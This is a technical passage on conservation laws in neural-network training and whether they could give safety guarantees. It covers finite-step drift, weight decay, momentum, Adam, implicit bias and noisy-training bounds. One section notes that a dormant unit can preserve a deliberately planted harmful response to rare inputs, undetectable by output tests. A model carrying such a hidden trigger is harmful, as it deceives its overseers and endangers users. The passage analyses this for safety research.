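Take the toy network at x = 1, where it computes f = ab, and let r = ab − y be its error on a target y. If the loss is r²/2, the gradient is (rb, ra), and one step of size η gives

a_new = a − ηrb and b_new = b − ηra.

When we square these and subtract, the terms in η cancel, as they did under gradient flow, but the terms in η² do not:

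a_new² − b_new² = (1 − η²r²)(a² − b²).

With η = 0.1 and r = 1, each step removes 1% of a² − b².

The error usually shrinks during training, which limits the total change in the conserved quantity. Starting from (2, 3) with a target of 2, the first error is 4, and one step of size 0.1 takes a² − b² from −5 to −4.2. Later errors are small, and training ends at about (0.89, 2.24) instead of the (0.84, 2.39) that gradient flow reaches. With steps of size 0.01, a² − b² changes by about 0.8% in total, compared with 16% for steps of 0.1.

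With noisy labels, a² − b² keeps shrinking throughout training, because no pair of weights fits every example and the errors on single examples never settle at zero. If r² stays around 1, steps of size 0.1 cut a² − b² to about 37% of its value every 100 steps, until a and b are almost equal in size. This takes both noise and finite steps. Random batches alone would not change a² − b², because the gradient of every batch obeys the same symmetry.

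Some conserved quantities stay constant even with finite steps. For the weights that feed a softmax, the gradient entries in each group add up to exactly zero. The sum of the weights in a group is linear in those weights, so its change has no second-order term, and a step of any size leaves it unchanged.

### A general bound on the drift

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, prove a bound for SGD that covers any smooth conserved quantity h with bounded curvature. The first-order change in h at each step is zero, because the gradient of h is perpendicular to every batch gradient. Only the second-order change is left, and adding it up over k steps gives

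E|h(θ_k) − h(θ_0)| ≤ ½ C_h C_L (η_0² + η_1² + … + η_{k−1}²).

Here E is the average over random batches, C_h limits the curvature of h, and C_L limits the average squared length of the gradient.

At a constant step size, the bound grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the step size falls as 1/k, the bound stays finite however long training lasts. Halving the step size and taking twice as many steps halves the bound. The bound is not especially tight. For the first step from (2, 3) above, the bound is 2.08 and the actual change is 0.8.

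### Weight decay

Most training also uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In continuous time this adds a term −λθ to gradient flow. For the toy network, the terms that involve the data cancel as before, leaving

d(a² − b²)/dt = −2λ(a² − b²),

so a² − b² shrinks as exp(−2λt), whatever the data. With λ = 0.0001 and steps of size 0.1, it halves about every 35,000 steps. With λ = 0.005, it halves about every 700.

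A conservation law still holds with weight decay, since exp(2λt)(a² − b²) is constant. Under a mild condition on the data, Marcotte and colleagues show that every law with weight decay comes from a law without it in this way. But the law now implies only that a² − b² decays from its starting value toward zero at a known rate.

Weight decay and finite steps can also balance each other. The gradient of a batch-normalised unit is perpendicular to its weight vector, so each finite step makes the vector slightly longer, by Pythagoras's theorem. Weight decay makes it shorter. Kunin and colleagues show that when the two effects cancel, the speed at which the vector turns depends only on the learning rate η and the weight decay coefficient λ, and not on the initial weights. It is about √(2ηλ) radians per step, or 0.26 degrees for η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001.

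Kunin and colleagues tested their formulas on VGG-16, an image classifier, during 100 passes through the Tiny ImageNet dataset. The predicted curves matched the measured ones almost perfectly. The softmax sums can be predicted before training begins, because their formula requires only the starting value and λ. The formulas for the squared lengths and their differences also require the sizes of the gradients during the run, so they can account for the drift only afterwards.

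### Measured drift in transformers

Tran and colleagues trained small vision transformers and small language models with the architecture of the open-weight Qwen-3 models, using plain SGD without weight decay and ten random seeds for each setting. In their plots, the conserved quantities drift roughly in proportion to the number of steps, and faster at higher learning rates. Control quantities that no conservation law covers, such as QᵀQ + KᵀK, drift further.

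The language-model runs were a mild test. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, training lasted 15,000 steps with a learning rate of at most 0.00001, so the squared learning rates add up to at most 0.0000015. The vision runs were a harder test, with learning rates of up to 0.003 on ImageNet.

Steady growth is weak evidence of a conservation law, because both conserved and ordinary quantities can grow linearly with the number of steps. Each step changes an ordinary quantity by an amount proportional to the learning rate η, and a conserved one by an amount proportional to η². A better test is to double η and check whether the drift after the same number of steps quadruples.

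With a softmax gate in a mixture-of-experts model, the sum of the gate's rows should not drift, apart from rounding errors, yet Tran and colleagues report the same steady growth as for the other laws. They also report it for normalised sigmoid gates, where the sum is not conserved even under gradient flow. The experiment may have tracked the wrong quantity, because their appendix describes a different sum, which adds up each expert's weights over the input dimensions.

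In a harder test, Nguyen and Montúfar trained a six-layer character-level transformer on Shakespeare for 20,000 steps of plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.01. The squared step sizes add up to 2, more than a million times the figure for WikiText-103. They used no weight decay, dropout or gradient clipping, any of which might have disturbed the laws. The model did learn, and by the end it wrote recognisable words laid out as dialogue between characters.

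They compared the drift in supposedly conserved differences, such as QᵀQ − KᵀK, with the drift in the corresponding sums, which served as a control. Both were divided by the initial size of the matrices. Many of the differences drifted less than the sums, especially for queries and keys. For values and outputs in two of the six layers, the differences drifted less only for the first 5,000 steps. Some of the conservation laws therefore failed within a short training run, even under conditions chosen to suit them.

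### Momentum

With momentum, each step follows a running average of past gradients, so the weights move like a ball rolling with friction. The continuous version is

d²θ/dt² + μ dθ/dt = −∇L(θ),

where μ is the friction. The gradient now sets the acceleration of the weights instead of their velocity. Writing q for a² − b², the toy network obeys

d²q/dt² + μ dq/dt = 2[(da/dt)² − (db/dt)²].

The data cancel once more, but the right-hand side is zero only when both weights move at the same speed. So q generally changes.

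Unlike gradient flow, these dynamics come from a Lagrangian, so Noether's theorem applies to symmetries that preserve both the kinetic energy and the loss. Rotating the weights preserves the kinetic energy because it leaves their speed unchanged, but multiplying a by 2 and dividing b by 2 changes the speed. With momentum, the rotation in a two-layer linear network therefore gives a conservation law and rescalings do not, which is the reverse of gradient flow.

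In *Keep the Momentum*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2024) counted the conservation laws that remain with momentum. A two-layer linear network with three hidden units conserves six quantities under gradient flow but usually three with momentum. A ReLU network of the same size has only rescaling symmetries, so it loses all three of its laws with momentum. They proved that no laws remain for two-layer ReLU networks without biases, and found none in computer calculations on small samples of deeper networks. Very wide linear networks, however, can have as many laws with momentum as without, or more.

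The laws that momentum does allow are versions of angular momentum. For a linear network with one input, one output and two hidden units, with incoming weights v₁ and v₂ and outgoing weights u₁ and u₂, the conserved quantity without friction is

u₁(du₂/dt) − u₂(du₁/dt) + v₁(dv₂/dt) − v₂(dv₁/dt).

With friction, this quantity decays as exp(−μt). Training normally starts with all velocities at zero, in which case the quantity is zero throughout and contains no information about the initial weights.

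In practice, momentum often changes less than this suggests. When friction is strong, the weights move almost as they would under gradient flow. Kunin and colleagues found that, for most standard settings, their formulas with momentum closely match those without it once time is rescaled. But when they raised the momentum coefficient to 0.99, so that each step kept 99% of the previous velocity, the softmax sums in VGG-16 oscillated instead of decaying smoothly.

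### Adam and other training rules

Developers usually train transformers with Adam or a related method. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. Without the averaging, only the sign of the gradient is left, so every weight moves by the same amount at each step.

Under this sign descent, |a| and |b| in the toy network grow or shrink together at the same speed, so training conserves |a| − |b|. Steps of size 0.1 take the weights from (2, 3) through (1.9, 2.9) to (1, 2), where the network computes 2x. Along the way, |a| − |b| stays exactly −1, while a² − b² goes from −5 to −3. The conservation law holds for finite steps too, as long as neither weight crosses zero.

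Other training rules conserve other quantities. One such rule is entropic mirror descent, which keeps weights positive by multiplying each weight's gradient by the weight itself.

| Training rule | Constant in the toy network |
|---|---|
| Gradient flow | a² − b² |
| Gradient flow with weight decay | exp(2λt)(a² − b²) |
| Momentum | Nothing |
| Sign descent | Absolute value of a minus absolute value of b |
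| Entropic mirror descent | a − b |

All five rules train the same network, with the same symmetry, so whether the quantity is conserved depends on the training rule as well as the architecture.

The law for sign descent does not extend to larger networks. Marcotte and colleagues (2025) counted the laws for two-layer linear networks and attention layers under sign descent and found none, except when the network has one input, one hidden unit and one output. Full Adam also averages past gradients, which seems unlikely to restore any laws. The hundreds of thousands of laws counted earlier for a single transformer block therefore have no known counterpart under the method developers normally use.

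### Finite steps as a change to the loss

To a good approximation, gradient descent with step size η follows gradient flow on a slightly different loss:

L(θ) + (η/4)‖∇L(θ)‖².

For a single weight θ with loss θ²/2, gradient descent with step size 0.1 moves θ from 1 to exactly 0.9 in one step. In the same time, gradient flow reaches 0.9048 on the original loss and 0.9003 on the modified loss.

Kunin and colleagues used this correction in 2020, and *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (Ziyin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) derives from it which symmetries survive finite steps. In the toy network, the squared length of the gradient is r²(a² + b²). The weights (2, 3) and (1, 6) compute the same function, but a² + b² is 13 for the first and 37 for the second, so the extra term breaks the rescaling symmetry. It pushes the weights towards equal sizes, at the same rate as in the exact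 calculation above. Rotations and translations do not change the length of the gradient, so those symmetries survive. For translations, this agrees with the exact conservation of the softmax sums.

The same term measures how far training is from being reversible. A forward step of 0.1 from θ = 1 gives 0.9, and a step back up the gradient at the new point gives 0.99 rather than 1. Ziyin and colleagues show that, for small steps, this gap agrees with three other measures of irreversibility, including entropy production from physics. In their numerical test, the four measures agree at low learning rates and differ at higher ones.

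This describes a tendency to move towards weights where the gradients are small. It is not a second law for training, because the extra term can rise at some steps and fall at others. Ziyin and colleagues looked for this tendency in a two-layer transformer that learned to reverse sequences of 16 symbols. After 1,000 steps, they raised or lowered the learning rate fivefold. The higher rate led to smaller fluctuations in the updates, whereas in a simple linear model it led to larger ones. The result fits the theory, but it comes from one small model trained with Adam, which the theory covers only if Adam's updates behave like the gradient of some function.

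### Breaking the symmetries on purpose

Developers can also change a conserved quantity directly. Between two training steps, they can replace the weights (2, 3) with (√6, √6), which takes a² − b² from −5 to 0 while the network still computes 6x. Marcotte and colleagues mention methods that steer layers towards this kind of balance to speed up training. Unlike the energy of an isolated engine, these quantities can be changed deliberately, so they fail the first test for a guarantee as soon as someone has a reason to change them.

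One can also remove the symmetry itself, as *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) does for the rotations in attention. The aim was to improve Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), an optimiser that works like a ball rolling without friction. Rotation symmetry conserves angular momentum, and when total energy is fixed, any energy that goes into rotating the weights can't be used to lower the loss.

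To remedy this, they add random vectors, which training does not adjust, to the queries and values in each head. These vectors give the head preferred directions, so rotating its weights changes its output. They draw new vectors for every batch because the weights could still rotate around a single fixed vector without changing the output. After training, they use the averages.

They tested this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on 500 million tokens (fragments of text). The rotations account for only about 0.5% of the dimensions in which the weights can move. The table gives the lower (better) validation loss of two runs.

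| Optimiser | With the symmetry | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| ECD | 3.93 | 3.35 |
| SGD with momentum | 3.84 | 3.67 |
| SOAP | 3.49 | 3.33 |
| AdamW | 3.38 | 3.53 |

The three optimisers that improved all respect the rotation symmetry at least approximately. AdamW, a version of Adam, had less to gain because it treats each weight separately and so does not respect the symmetry. The models also used the new directions. Many heads learned to pay more attention to words that start sentences, such as "Given" and "Considering", and less to garbled characters.

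The benefit depends heavily on the activation function. The models in the table used one with trainable slopes. With the more common GELU, the average improvement for ECD fell from 0.49 to 0.03, and the gains on a set of logic puzzles were not statistically significant.

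## Whether a quantity conserved in training constrains what the network does

Even if training followed gradient flow exactly, its conserved quantities would pass only the first of the four tests. The second test requires that a quantity depend on what the network does, and some AI safety researchers think these quantities fail it. In their view, a conserved quantity only describes where the weights lie along directions that leave the network's function unchanged. The toy network, for example, can compute the same function with many different values of a² − b², whereas a gas with more energy behaves differently from the same gas with less.

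### Same behaviour, different conserved values

The argument applies to any smooth quantity h that gradient flow conserves on every dataset:

1. The gradient of h is perpendicular to the loss gradient of every possible example.
2. Moving the weights along ∇h therefore leaves the loss on every example unchanged.
3. If the loss can detect every change in the output, the output on every input must stay the same too.
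4. Meanwhile h rises at the rate ∇h · ∇h = |∇h|², which is positive wherever ∇h is not zero.

So two networks can behave identically but have different values of h. The second step is the earlier result that every conserved quantity comes from a symmetry of the loss. Nguyen and Montúfar also prove the third step, which is that if the loss can detect every change in the output, every symmetry of the loss is also a symmetry of the network's function.

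In the toy network, following ∇h for a time s multiplies a by e^(2s) and divides b by the same factor. Starting from (a, b) = (2, 3), s = 0.1 gives about (2.44, 2.46). The network still computes 6x, but a² − b² has risen from −5 to about −0.07.

*Symmetries, Flat Minima, and the Conserved Quantities of Gradient Flow* (Zhao, Ganev and colleagues, 2022) describes the same fact geometrically. Symmetries stretch each minimum of the loss into a valley of equally good weights, and conserved quantities are coordinates along the valley. The paper also relates these coordinates to the speed of training and the sharpness of the minimum. For the toy network, both depend on a² + b², which equals √(h² + 4(ab)²). When the network computes 2x, this is about 6.4 if h = −5 and 35.2 if h = −35. The network with h = −35 learns 5.5 times as fast at that point, but with squared error at x = 1, gradient descent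 becomes unstable there at step sizes above about 0.057, compared with 0.31 for the network with h = −5. Both networks still compute 2x, so h affects the course of training but not the function the network learns.

The condition on the loss is mild. For any two different outputs, the losses must differ on at least one label. Squared error and absolute error meet this condition, and so does cross-entropy if "output" means the model's probabilities rather than its raw scores.

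A loss that ignores part of the output is a more serious exception. Suppose a network has two outputs and the loss depends only on the first. A weight that affects only the second output never receives a gradient, so training conserves it, and it helps determine what the network does. Freezing the weight would give the same guarantee. The argument also doesn't cover quantities that training conserves only on special data. The ratio in the earlier example with cyclically shifted inputs is one such quantity, and the network's function determines it.

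### When a conserved value rules out a function

The proof compares networks at a single moment, so it does not cover what they can learn later. Two networks that behave the same now but have different conserved values sometimes cannot learn the same things.

A single ReLU neuron, f(x) = a·ReLU(bx), that starts at a = 2 and b = 1 never outputs a negative number under gradient flow, whatever the training data. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² at 3, so a² = 3 + b² never falls below 3. Since a changes continuously, it would have to pass through zero to become negative, so it stays positive. ReLU(bx) is never negative, so its product with a isn't either.

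Suppose the data follow y = −x for positive x. Training lowers b until it reaches zero, where a is about 1.73 and the neuron outputs zero for every input. The gradient there is also zero, under the usual convention that ReLU has slope zero at zero, so training stops without fitting the data.

A network that starts from a = 1 and b = 2 also computes 2·ReLU(x), but its a² − b² is −3, so a can cross zero. Gradient flow takes the weights to about (−0.55, 1.82), where the network fits the data perfectly. The two networks give the same outputs before training, but only this one can learn to give a negative output.

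Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino (2024), in *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks*, prove that in networks with one hidden layer and a single output, gradient flow cannot change the sign of a neuron's output weight if the square of that weight exceeds the sum of the squares of the neuron's input weights. The difference between these two quantities is conserved, but its value does not rule out any function by itself, because any neuron with non-zero input and output weights can be rescaled to have any conserved value without changing what it computes. For a neuron a·ReLU(bx), the weights (a, b) = (2, 1) and (−2, 1) both give a² − b² = 3, though they compute 2·ReLU(x) and −2·ReLU(x). Gradient flow cannot move between them because the weights with a² − b² = 3 form two separate branches, one with positive a and one with negative a, and it stays on the branch where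 it starts.

In one experiment, a network with two hidden neurons had to learn −(x₁ + x₂) from 8,000 random points. Training failed when both neurons started with positive output weights that could not change sign. When one neuron was rescaled so that its output weight could change sign, the network learned the function. Training used gradient descent with a small step size, which changed the conserved values by less than 1%.

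In a second experiment, networks with two to nine hidden neurons were trained to classify breast cancer data, with 100 random starts for each setting. The average test loss was lower when more neurons could change sign, and it depended on the number of such neurons rather than their share of the total.

If a negative output opened a valve in a chemical plant, the neuron that starts at (2, 1) would never open it, however misleading its training data. This is a real limit on safety-relevant behaviour, but it is easy to lose:

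- **A second neuron.** Add one that starts with an output weight of −2 and an input weight of 1. Neither output weight can change sign, but the neurons' contributions can now add up to a negative number. On the data y = −x, gradient flow ends with one neuron contributing 1.54x and the other −2.54x.
- **A large step.** For one example with x = 1 and y = −1, a single step of size 1 takes the weights from (2, 1) to (−1, −5). The network then outputs −5 at x = −1. In this example, the sign of a is safe as long as the step size times the error stays below 1.
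- **An edit.** Replacing (2, 1) with (1, 2) removes the limit but leaves the network's current behaviour unchanged, so no test of its outputs would reveal the edit.

Wide networks usually start with output weights of both signs. Nurisso and colleagues also find that, with common initializations, neurons that cannot change sign become very unlikely when there are many inputs and hidden neurons. If a network has several inputs and several outputs, the branches connect, because a neuron's output weights form a vector that can turn to the opposite direction without shrinking to zero. Language models have tens of thousands of outputs, one for each possible next token, so this obstacle seems unlikely to limit them, although the theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer.

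A designer can guarantee that outputs are never negative by replacing negative outputs with zero. This works for any number of neurons and any step size, and doesn't rely on a conserved quantity.

### When conserved values choose between solutions

A conserved value that rules nothing out can still affect behaviour by influencing which of several solutions training reaches. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that such solutions can behave differently on new inputs, so tests and evaluations cannot provide enough assurance for widely deployed general-purpose systems.

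A model with two input features is enough to show the effect. Let f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with each weight written as wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², and let training adjust the u's and v's. If gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to wᵢ, gradient flow gives

duᵢ/dt = −2gᵢuᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = 2gᵢvᵢ,

so the product uᵢvᵢ stays constant. If every u and v starts at α, both products equal α² throughout training, and the network initially outputs zero whatever the value of α.

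If we train on a single example with input (1, 2) and target 2, any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 2 fit it perfectly. The slope g₂ is always twice g₁, so the solution has the form w₁ = 2α² sinh(z) and w₂ = 2α² sinh(2z), where the target determines z.

| α² | w₁, the output at (1, 0) | w₂, the output at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
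| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1.00 |

All five networks start with the same behaviour, train on the same data and end with zero error. But on the unseen input (1, 0), their outputs range from 0.40 to almost zero.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out the general rule for this model with any number of features. If gradient flow reaches zero error, it reaches the solution that minimises

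Q(w) = α² Σ q(wᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

For large α, this amounts to minimising the sum of the squared weights, which spreads the weight over many features. For small α, it amounts to minimising the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which favours solutions that use only a few features. In the example, the solution with the smallest sum of squares is (0.4, 0.8), and the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is (0, 1).

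The difference can be large when only a few of many features matter. If r features out of d are relevant, a model with small α needs a number of examples proportional to r ln d, while one with large α needs a number proportional to d. For 5 relevant features out of 1,000, r ln d is about 35. With too few examples, the large-α model still fits the training data perfectly but predicts badly on new data. But the theorem guarantees a solution close to the smallest sum of absolute values only when α is exponentially small, which may be impractical.

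This answers the negative argument better than the ReLU neuron does, because it concerns ordinary learning rather than a failure to learn. Someone who knows the starting function, the data and the training rule can use α² to predict what the finished network will do on new inputs. But α² gives no information about the network's behaviour to someone who has only the finished network, because one can change uᵢvᵢ to any other positive value while keeping uᵢ² − vᵢ² the same. A safety inspector would therefore need a reliable record of the whole training run.

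The selection effect also requires data that leave the function undetermined. A second training example at (1, 0) would fix w₁, and every α would then give the same answer. In the earlier example of a linear network UVᵀ that learns to output its input, the data fix the function completely. Nguyen and Montúfar show that the starting value of H = UᵀU − VᵀV then determines UᵀU after training, which is (H + √(H² + 4I))/2, where I is the identity matrix. If H is diagonal with entries 3 and 0, the first layer, Vᵀ, shrinks one direction to about 55% of its length, and U stretches it back by a factor of 1.82. The conserved quantity determines how much each layer stretches or shrinks its input, but every such network computes the same function.

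A small α does not favour safe solutions either. Suppose the output is how far a system trusts a user, x₁ is the user's claim to have permission, and x₂ is a verified record of that permission. In training, the two always appear together as (1, 2). With α² = 0.001, the trained system gives almost no weight to the claim, and a user who makes the claim without a record gets a trust score of only 0.03. But this is only because the record is the larger number. If the claim were encoded as 2 and the record as 1, the same α² would put almost all the weight on the claim, and a user who claimed permission without having it would get a score of 1.97 out of 2.

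A small α biases training toward solutions with fewer features, but the simplest rule that fits the data may not be the one the developers intended. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues raise a similar concern about Bayesian learning, which can favour a simple misaligned solution over a more complex aligned one. The conserved quantity therefore fails the fourth test, because it distinguishes solutions by how many features they use, not by whether their behaviour is harmful or useful.

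### Balance between layers and feature learning

In the two-feature model, α sets both the conserved value and the overall size of the starting weights. Changing only the balance between layers, with the overall size fixed, separates the two. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) examines how this balance affects feature learning, in which training changes what the hidden units respond to. The alternative is lazy learning, in which the units' responses barely change and the network mostly learns new ways to combine them.

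A hidden unit has an output weight a and a vector w of input weights, and the gradient for w is proportional to a. One version of the unit has a = 2 and |w| = 0.5, and another has a = 0.5 and |w| = 2. Both compute the same function at the start, but in the first version the gradient for w is four times as large and w is a quarter as long, so the direction of w turns 16 times as fast. Gradient flow conserves a² − |w|², which is 3.75 for the first version and −3.75 for the second, so the imbalance lasts throughout training. If the layers have different learning rates, the conserved quantity also depends on those rates.

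The paper finds that fast feature learning in linear networks occurs only when the layers start balanced. In ReLU networks, larger output weights can make it faster still. The direction of a ReLU unit's input weights w determines which inputs switch it on, so turning w quickly lets the unit adapt to the data. In one experiment, a wide ReLU network was trained to match the outputs of a narrow one. When the weights started small overall, with relatively large output weights, the wide network's units lined up closely with the narrow network's, and the test loss was lowest. With relatively large input weights, the units did not line up at all.

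In Nurisso and colleagues' theorem, larger output weights prevent a neuron from changing sign. The same conserved value can therefore stop a tiny network from learning but help a wide one learn, depending on whether the network already has neurons of both signs.

In further experiments in *Get rich quick*, initialisations that favoured the earlier layers reduced the number of examples needed to learn hierarchical data. They also shortened the time to grokking, when a network suddenly starts to generalise long after memorising its training data, and made the early layers of image classifiers easier to interpret. This is good evidence that the initial balance affects what networks learn. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because faster generalisation can help a network learn harmful skills as well as useful ones. More interpretable layers might help people find a problem, but they do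 not put an upper limit on how often it occurs.

### Symmetries that hold only near one solution

The negative argument is weakest for symmetries that depend on the training data or on the current weights. A ReLU unit is dead if its input is never positive, so it always outputs zero. Its outgoing weights then have no effect, and training conserves them. If the unit is dead for every possible input, these weights never affect the network's behaviour. But a unit that is dead on all the training data may still switch on for a new input, and the conserved weights can then affect the output.

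For example, suppose that one unit adds c·ReLU(x − 5) to a network's output, and that every training input lies between 0 and 4. The unit never switches on during training, so c receives no gradient and keeps its starting value, unless weight decay slowly shrinks it. At x = 7, the unit adds 2c to the output. If c started at 3 and there is no weight decay, the unit still adds 6 after training, however long the training lasts.

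Here a conserved quantity does determine behaviour on a new input, but the behaviour that training preserves may well be dangerous. If a network already has a harmful response to some rare input, further training that never activates the units responsible will leave them unchanged. Someone could plant such a response deliberately. The conservation law also cannot guarantee good behaviour under later training, because it would stop holding as soon as the training data included an example such as x = 7.

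Hidden ReLU units that stay on for every training input can also add conservation laws, because they act as linear units. Three such units together conserve six numbers instead of three. Mixing their weights can leave every output on the training data unchanged, but it may change the outputs for new inputs that would have switched one of the units off.

Zhao and colleagues constructed a broader class of data-dependent symmetries, which work for almost any activation function. They used these symmetries to turn one trained network into several that perform similarly but not identically on new inputs. In preliminary experiments, combining these networks improved robustness to some adversarial attacks, which alter inputs to cause errors. Symmetries that leave the network's function unchanged could not have helped, because all the copies would have made the same errors.

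### Symmetries of the random starting weights

Another suggestion is to look for useful symmetries in the distribution of initial weights. With the usual random initialization, rotating a layer's activations gives an equally likely pattern. In a wide network, these rotations form a very large group of symmetries, which theorists use to simplify calculations. The hope is that trained networks keep some of this symmetry, at least approximately.

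These symmetries concern all the networks that a developer might have started with, so they do more than relabel one network's weights. But they restrict averages and probabilities more than they restrict any one network. For instance, if half of all initial networks compute 2·ReLU(x) and the other half compute −2·ReLU(x), the average output is zero for every input, although no individual network outputs zero for positive x. Training on particular data also breaks the symmetry. The suggestion does not yet include a quantity that limits behaviour. To find one, its supporters would have to work out how training changes the whole distribution over weights.

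## Quantities that only fall during training, and the second law for noisy training

The most familiar monotone quantity in training is the loss. Under gradient flow it changes at the rate

dL/dt = ∇L · dθ/dt = −|∇L|²,

which is never positive. Unlike a² − b², the loss depends on what the network does, at least on the training data. Suppose a model has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.01 on 1,000 requests that it should refuse. Any request that it refuses with a probability below one half has a loss above ln 2, or about 0.69, so there can be at most 14 of these. Further gradient flow on the same requests cannot raise the average loss, so the limit of 14 still holds however long training lasts.

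This does limit behaviour, but only on those 1,000 requests and only until someone trains on a different loss. If the requests are part of a larger training set, the loss on them can rise while the overall average falls. With finite steps, the overall average can also rise.

### The edge of stability

In a direction where the loss has curvature S, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom of the valley by 1 − ηS. If S is above 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step lands on the opposite side of the valley and further out. With η = 0.01, the threshold is 200. At a curvature of 210, the distance grows by 10% per step and the loss in that direction grows by 21%.

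The sharpness is the largest curvature at the current weights. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that when every step uses the full training set, the sharpness climbs to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers there. The loss goes up at some steps but still falls in the long run. If the learning rate drops partway through training, the sharpness immediately starts climbing again and stops at the new, higher value of 2/η.

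Damian, Nichani and Lee, in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why training doesn't diverge. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, mentions a loss with two weights that is almost simple enough to follow by hand:

f(x, y) = yx²/2 − εy, where ε is small.

The valley floor is at x = 0, and the sharpness there is y. The two updates are

x_new = (1 − ηy)x and y_new = y + η(ε − x²/2).

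With η = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, y grows by 0.003 per step while x is close to zero, until y passes 2/0.3 ≈ 6.67. Then x grows while flipping sign at every step, and the loss rises from about −0.07 towards zero. Once |x| exceeds 0.14, x²/2 is larger than ε and y falls. When y is back below 6.67, x shrinks and the cycle can begin again. Berthier's main example has extra terms that damp these cycles, as happens in real networks.

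Averaging out the oscillations gives a smooth path, which *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) models as gradient flow on the loss with the sharpness constrained to at most 2/η. The constraint only removes part of the movement down the gradient, so the loss along this path never rises. This recovers a monotone quantity for finite steps, but it is the loss at the centre of the oscillations, not at the actual weights.

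Berthier derives the central flow as a limit of gradient descent, but calls the derivation formal rather than rigorous, and can construct artificial losses for which the prediction fails. According to *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, the approximation gets worse at large learning rates, is less accurate for cross-entropy than for squared error, and may not work for ReLU networks. One rival model, from *Edge Flow* (2026), reproduces the overshoot in sharpness when training first reaches the threshold, which the central flow leaves out. In the experiments of *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026), every flow that includes self-stabilisation stayed more than ten times closer to real gradient descent than a flow without it.

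We can infer little about behaviour from the limit on sharpness, because the toy network can compute the same function at very different levels of sharpness. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) notes that training with small random batches typically settles at a sharpness below 2/η.

### A second law for noisy training

Randomness makes it hard to say anything definite about a single training run, but it allows a law about the distribution of the weights over many runs. Suppose that the next state of a system depends only on its present state and on chance, and that the probabilities don't change over time. This is a time-invariant Markov process. A stationary distribution p_∞ is one that the process leaves unchanged. If p_t is the distribution at time t, the second law for Markov processes states that

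D(p_t‖p_∞) never increases.

This follows from the data-processing inequality, because each step applies the same random operation to p_t and p_∞ and leaves p_∞ unchanged.

For example, suppose a system in state A switches to B with probability 10% at each step, and a system in B switches to A with probability 30%. The stationary distribution is 75% A and 25% B. If we start from half and half, one step gives 60% A and 40% B, and the divergence falls from 0.144 to 0.054 nats. The ordinary entropy also falls, from 0.693 to 0.673 nats, so a falling divergence does not imply rising entropy.

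Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, turn the second law into a guarantee about trained networks. They study Langevin dynamics, which is gradient flow with random noise of equal strength in every direction:

dθ = −∇L dt − (λ/β)θ dt + √(2/β) dW.

Here dW is the noise and β is the inverse temperature, so a large β means little noise. The middle term is a weak weight decay. If the initial weights are Gaussian with variance 1/λ, the stationary distribution is the initial distribution p_0 reweighted to favour low loss:

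p_∞(θ) = p_0(θ) exp(−βL(θ)) / Z,

where Z makes the total probability one. Inserting this into the definition of KL divergence gives, at any time t,

D(p_t‖p_∞) = D(p_t‖p_0) + βE_t[L] + ln Z,

where E_t[L] is the average loss over runs at time t. At time zero the first term on the right vanishes, leaving βE_0[L] + ln Z. The second law says that the value at time t is no larger than the value at time zero. The unknown ln Z cancels, and

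D(p_t‖p_0) ≤ β(E_0[L] − E_t[L]) ≤ βE_0[L].

So the distribution over weights can move away from its starting point by at most β nats for each unit by which training lowers the average loss. The derivation also shows that E_t[L] + D(p_t‖p_0)/β, which corresponds to free energy in physics, only falls during noisy training. The average loss itself can rise for a while, but never above its initial value.

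### From divergence to test error

A network can do much better on its training data than on new data, because training chose the weights to fit that data. For a network chosen before anyone looks at the data there is no such problem. The probability that its true error exceeds its error on N examples by more than ε is at most exp(−2Nε²). A standard result, the PAC-Bayes theorem, extends this to networks that depend on the data, at a price set by how far training has moved the distribution over weights. Combined with the bound above, it shows that with probability 1 − δ over the choice of dataset,

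average gap between test and training error ≤ √[(βE_0[L] + ln(1/δ)) / 2N].

The number of weights does not appear, and neither does the length of training.

Suppose a two-class classifier starts with a loss of 0.69, the value for guessing. With β = 10,000, a million examples and δ = 0.05, the sum in the numerator is 6,900 + 3, and the gap is at most 0.059. Harel and colleagues also state a looser version in their abstract and main theorem, with N in place of 2N, which gives 0.083. Under the looser version, if the average training error is 2%, the average test error is at most 10.3%.

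The bound also resembles a ban on perpetual motion. If someone assigns the labels at random, the test error is 50% whatever the network does, so the average training error at this temperature must be at least 41.7%, and no network, however large, can memorise the labels.

The size of the network still matters because it affects which temperatures are usable. Near a minimum with d curved directions, the noise adds about d/(2β) to the loss. At β = 10,000, a thousand such directions add 0.05, but 100,000 of them would add 5, far more than the initial loss. Harel and colleagues analyze linear regression and find that the noise does little harm if β is much larger than the number of weights, while the bound is useful if β is much smaller than N. For neural networks they rely on experiments. On four small two-class problems, including versions of MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers),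 they could tune β so that the training error plus the bound stayed below 50%, though they concede that the bounds were not very tight.

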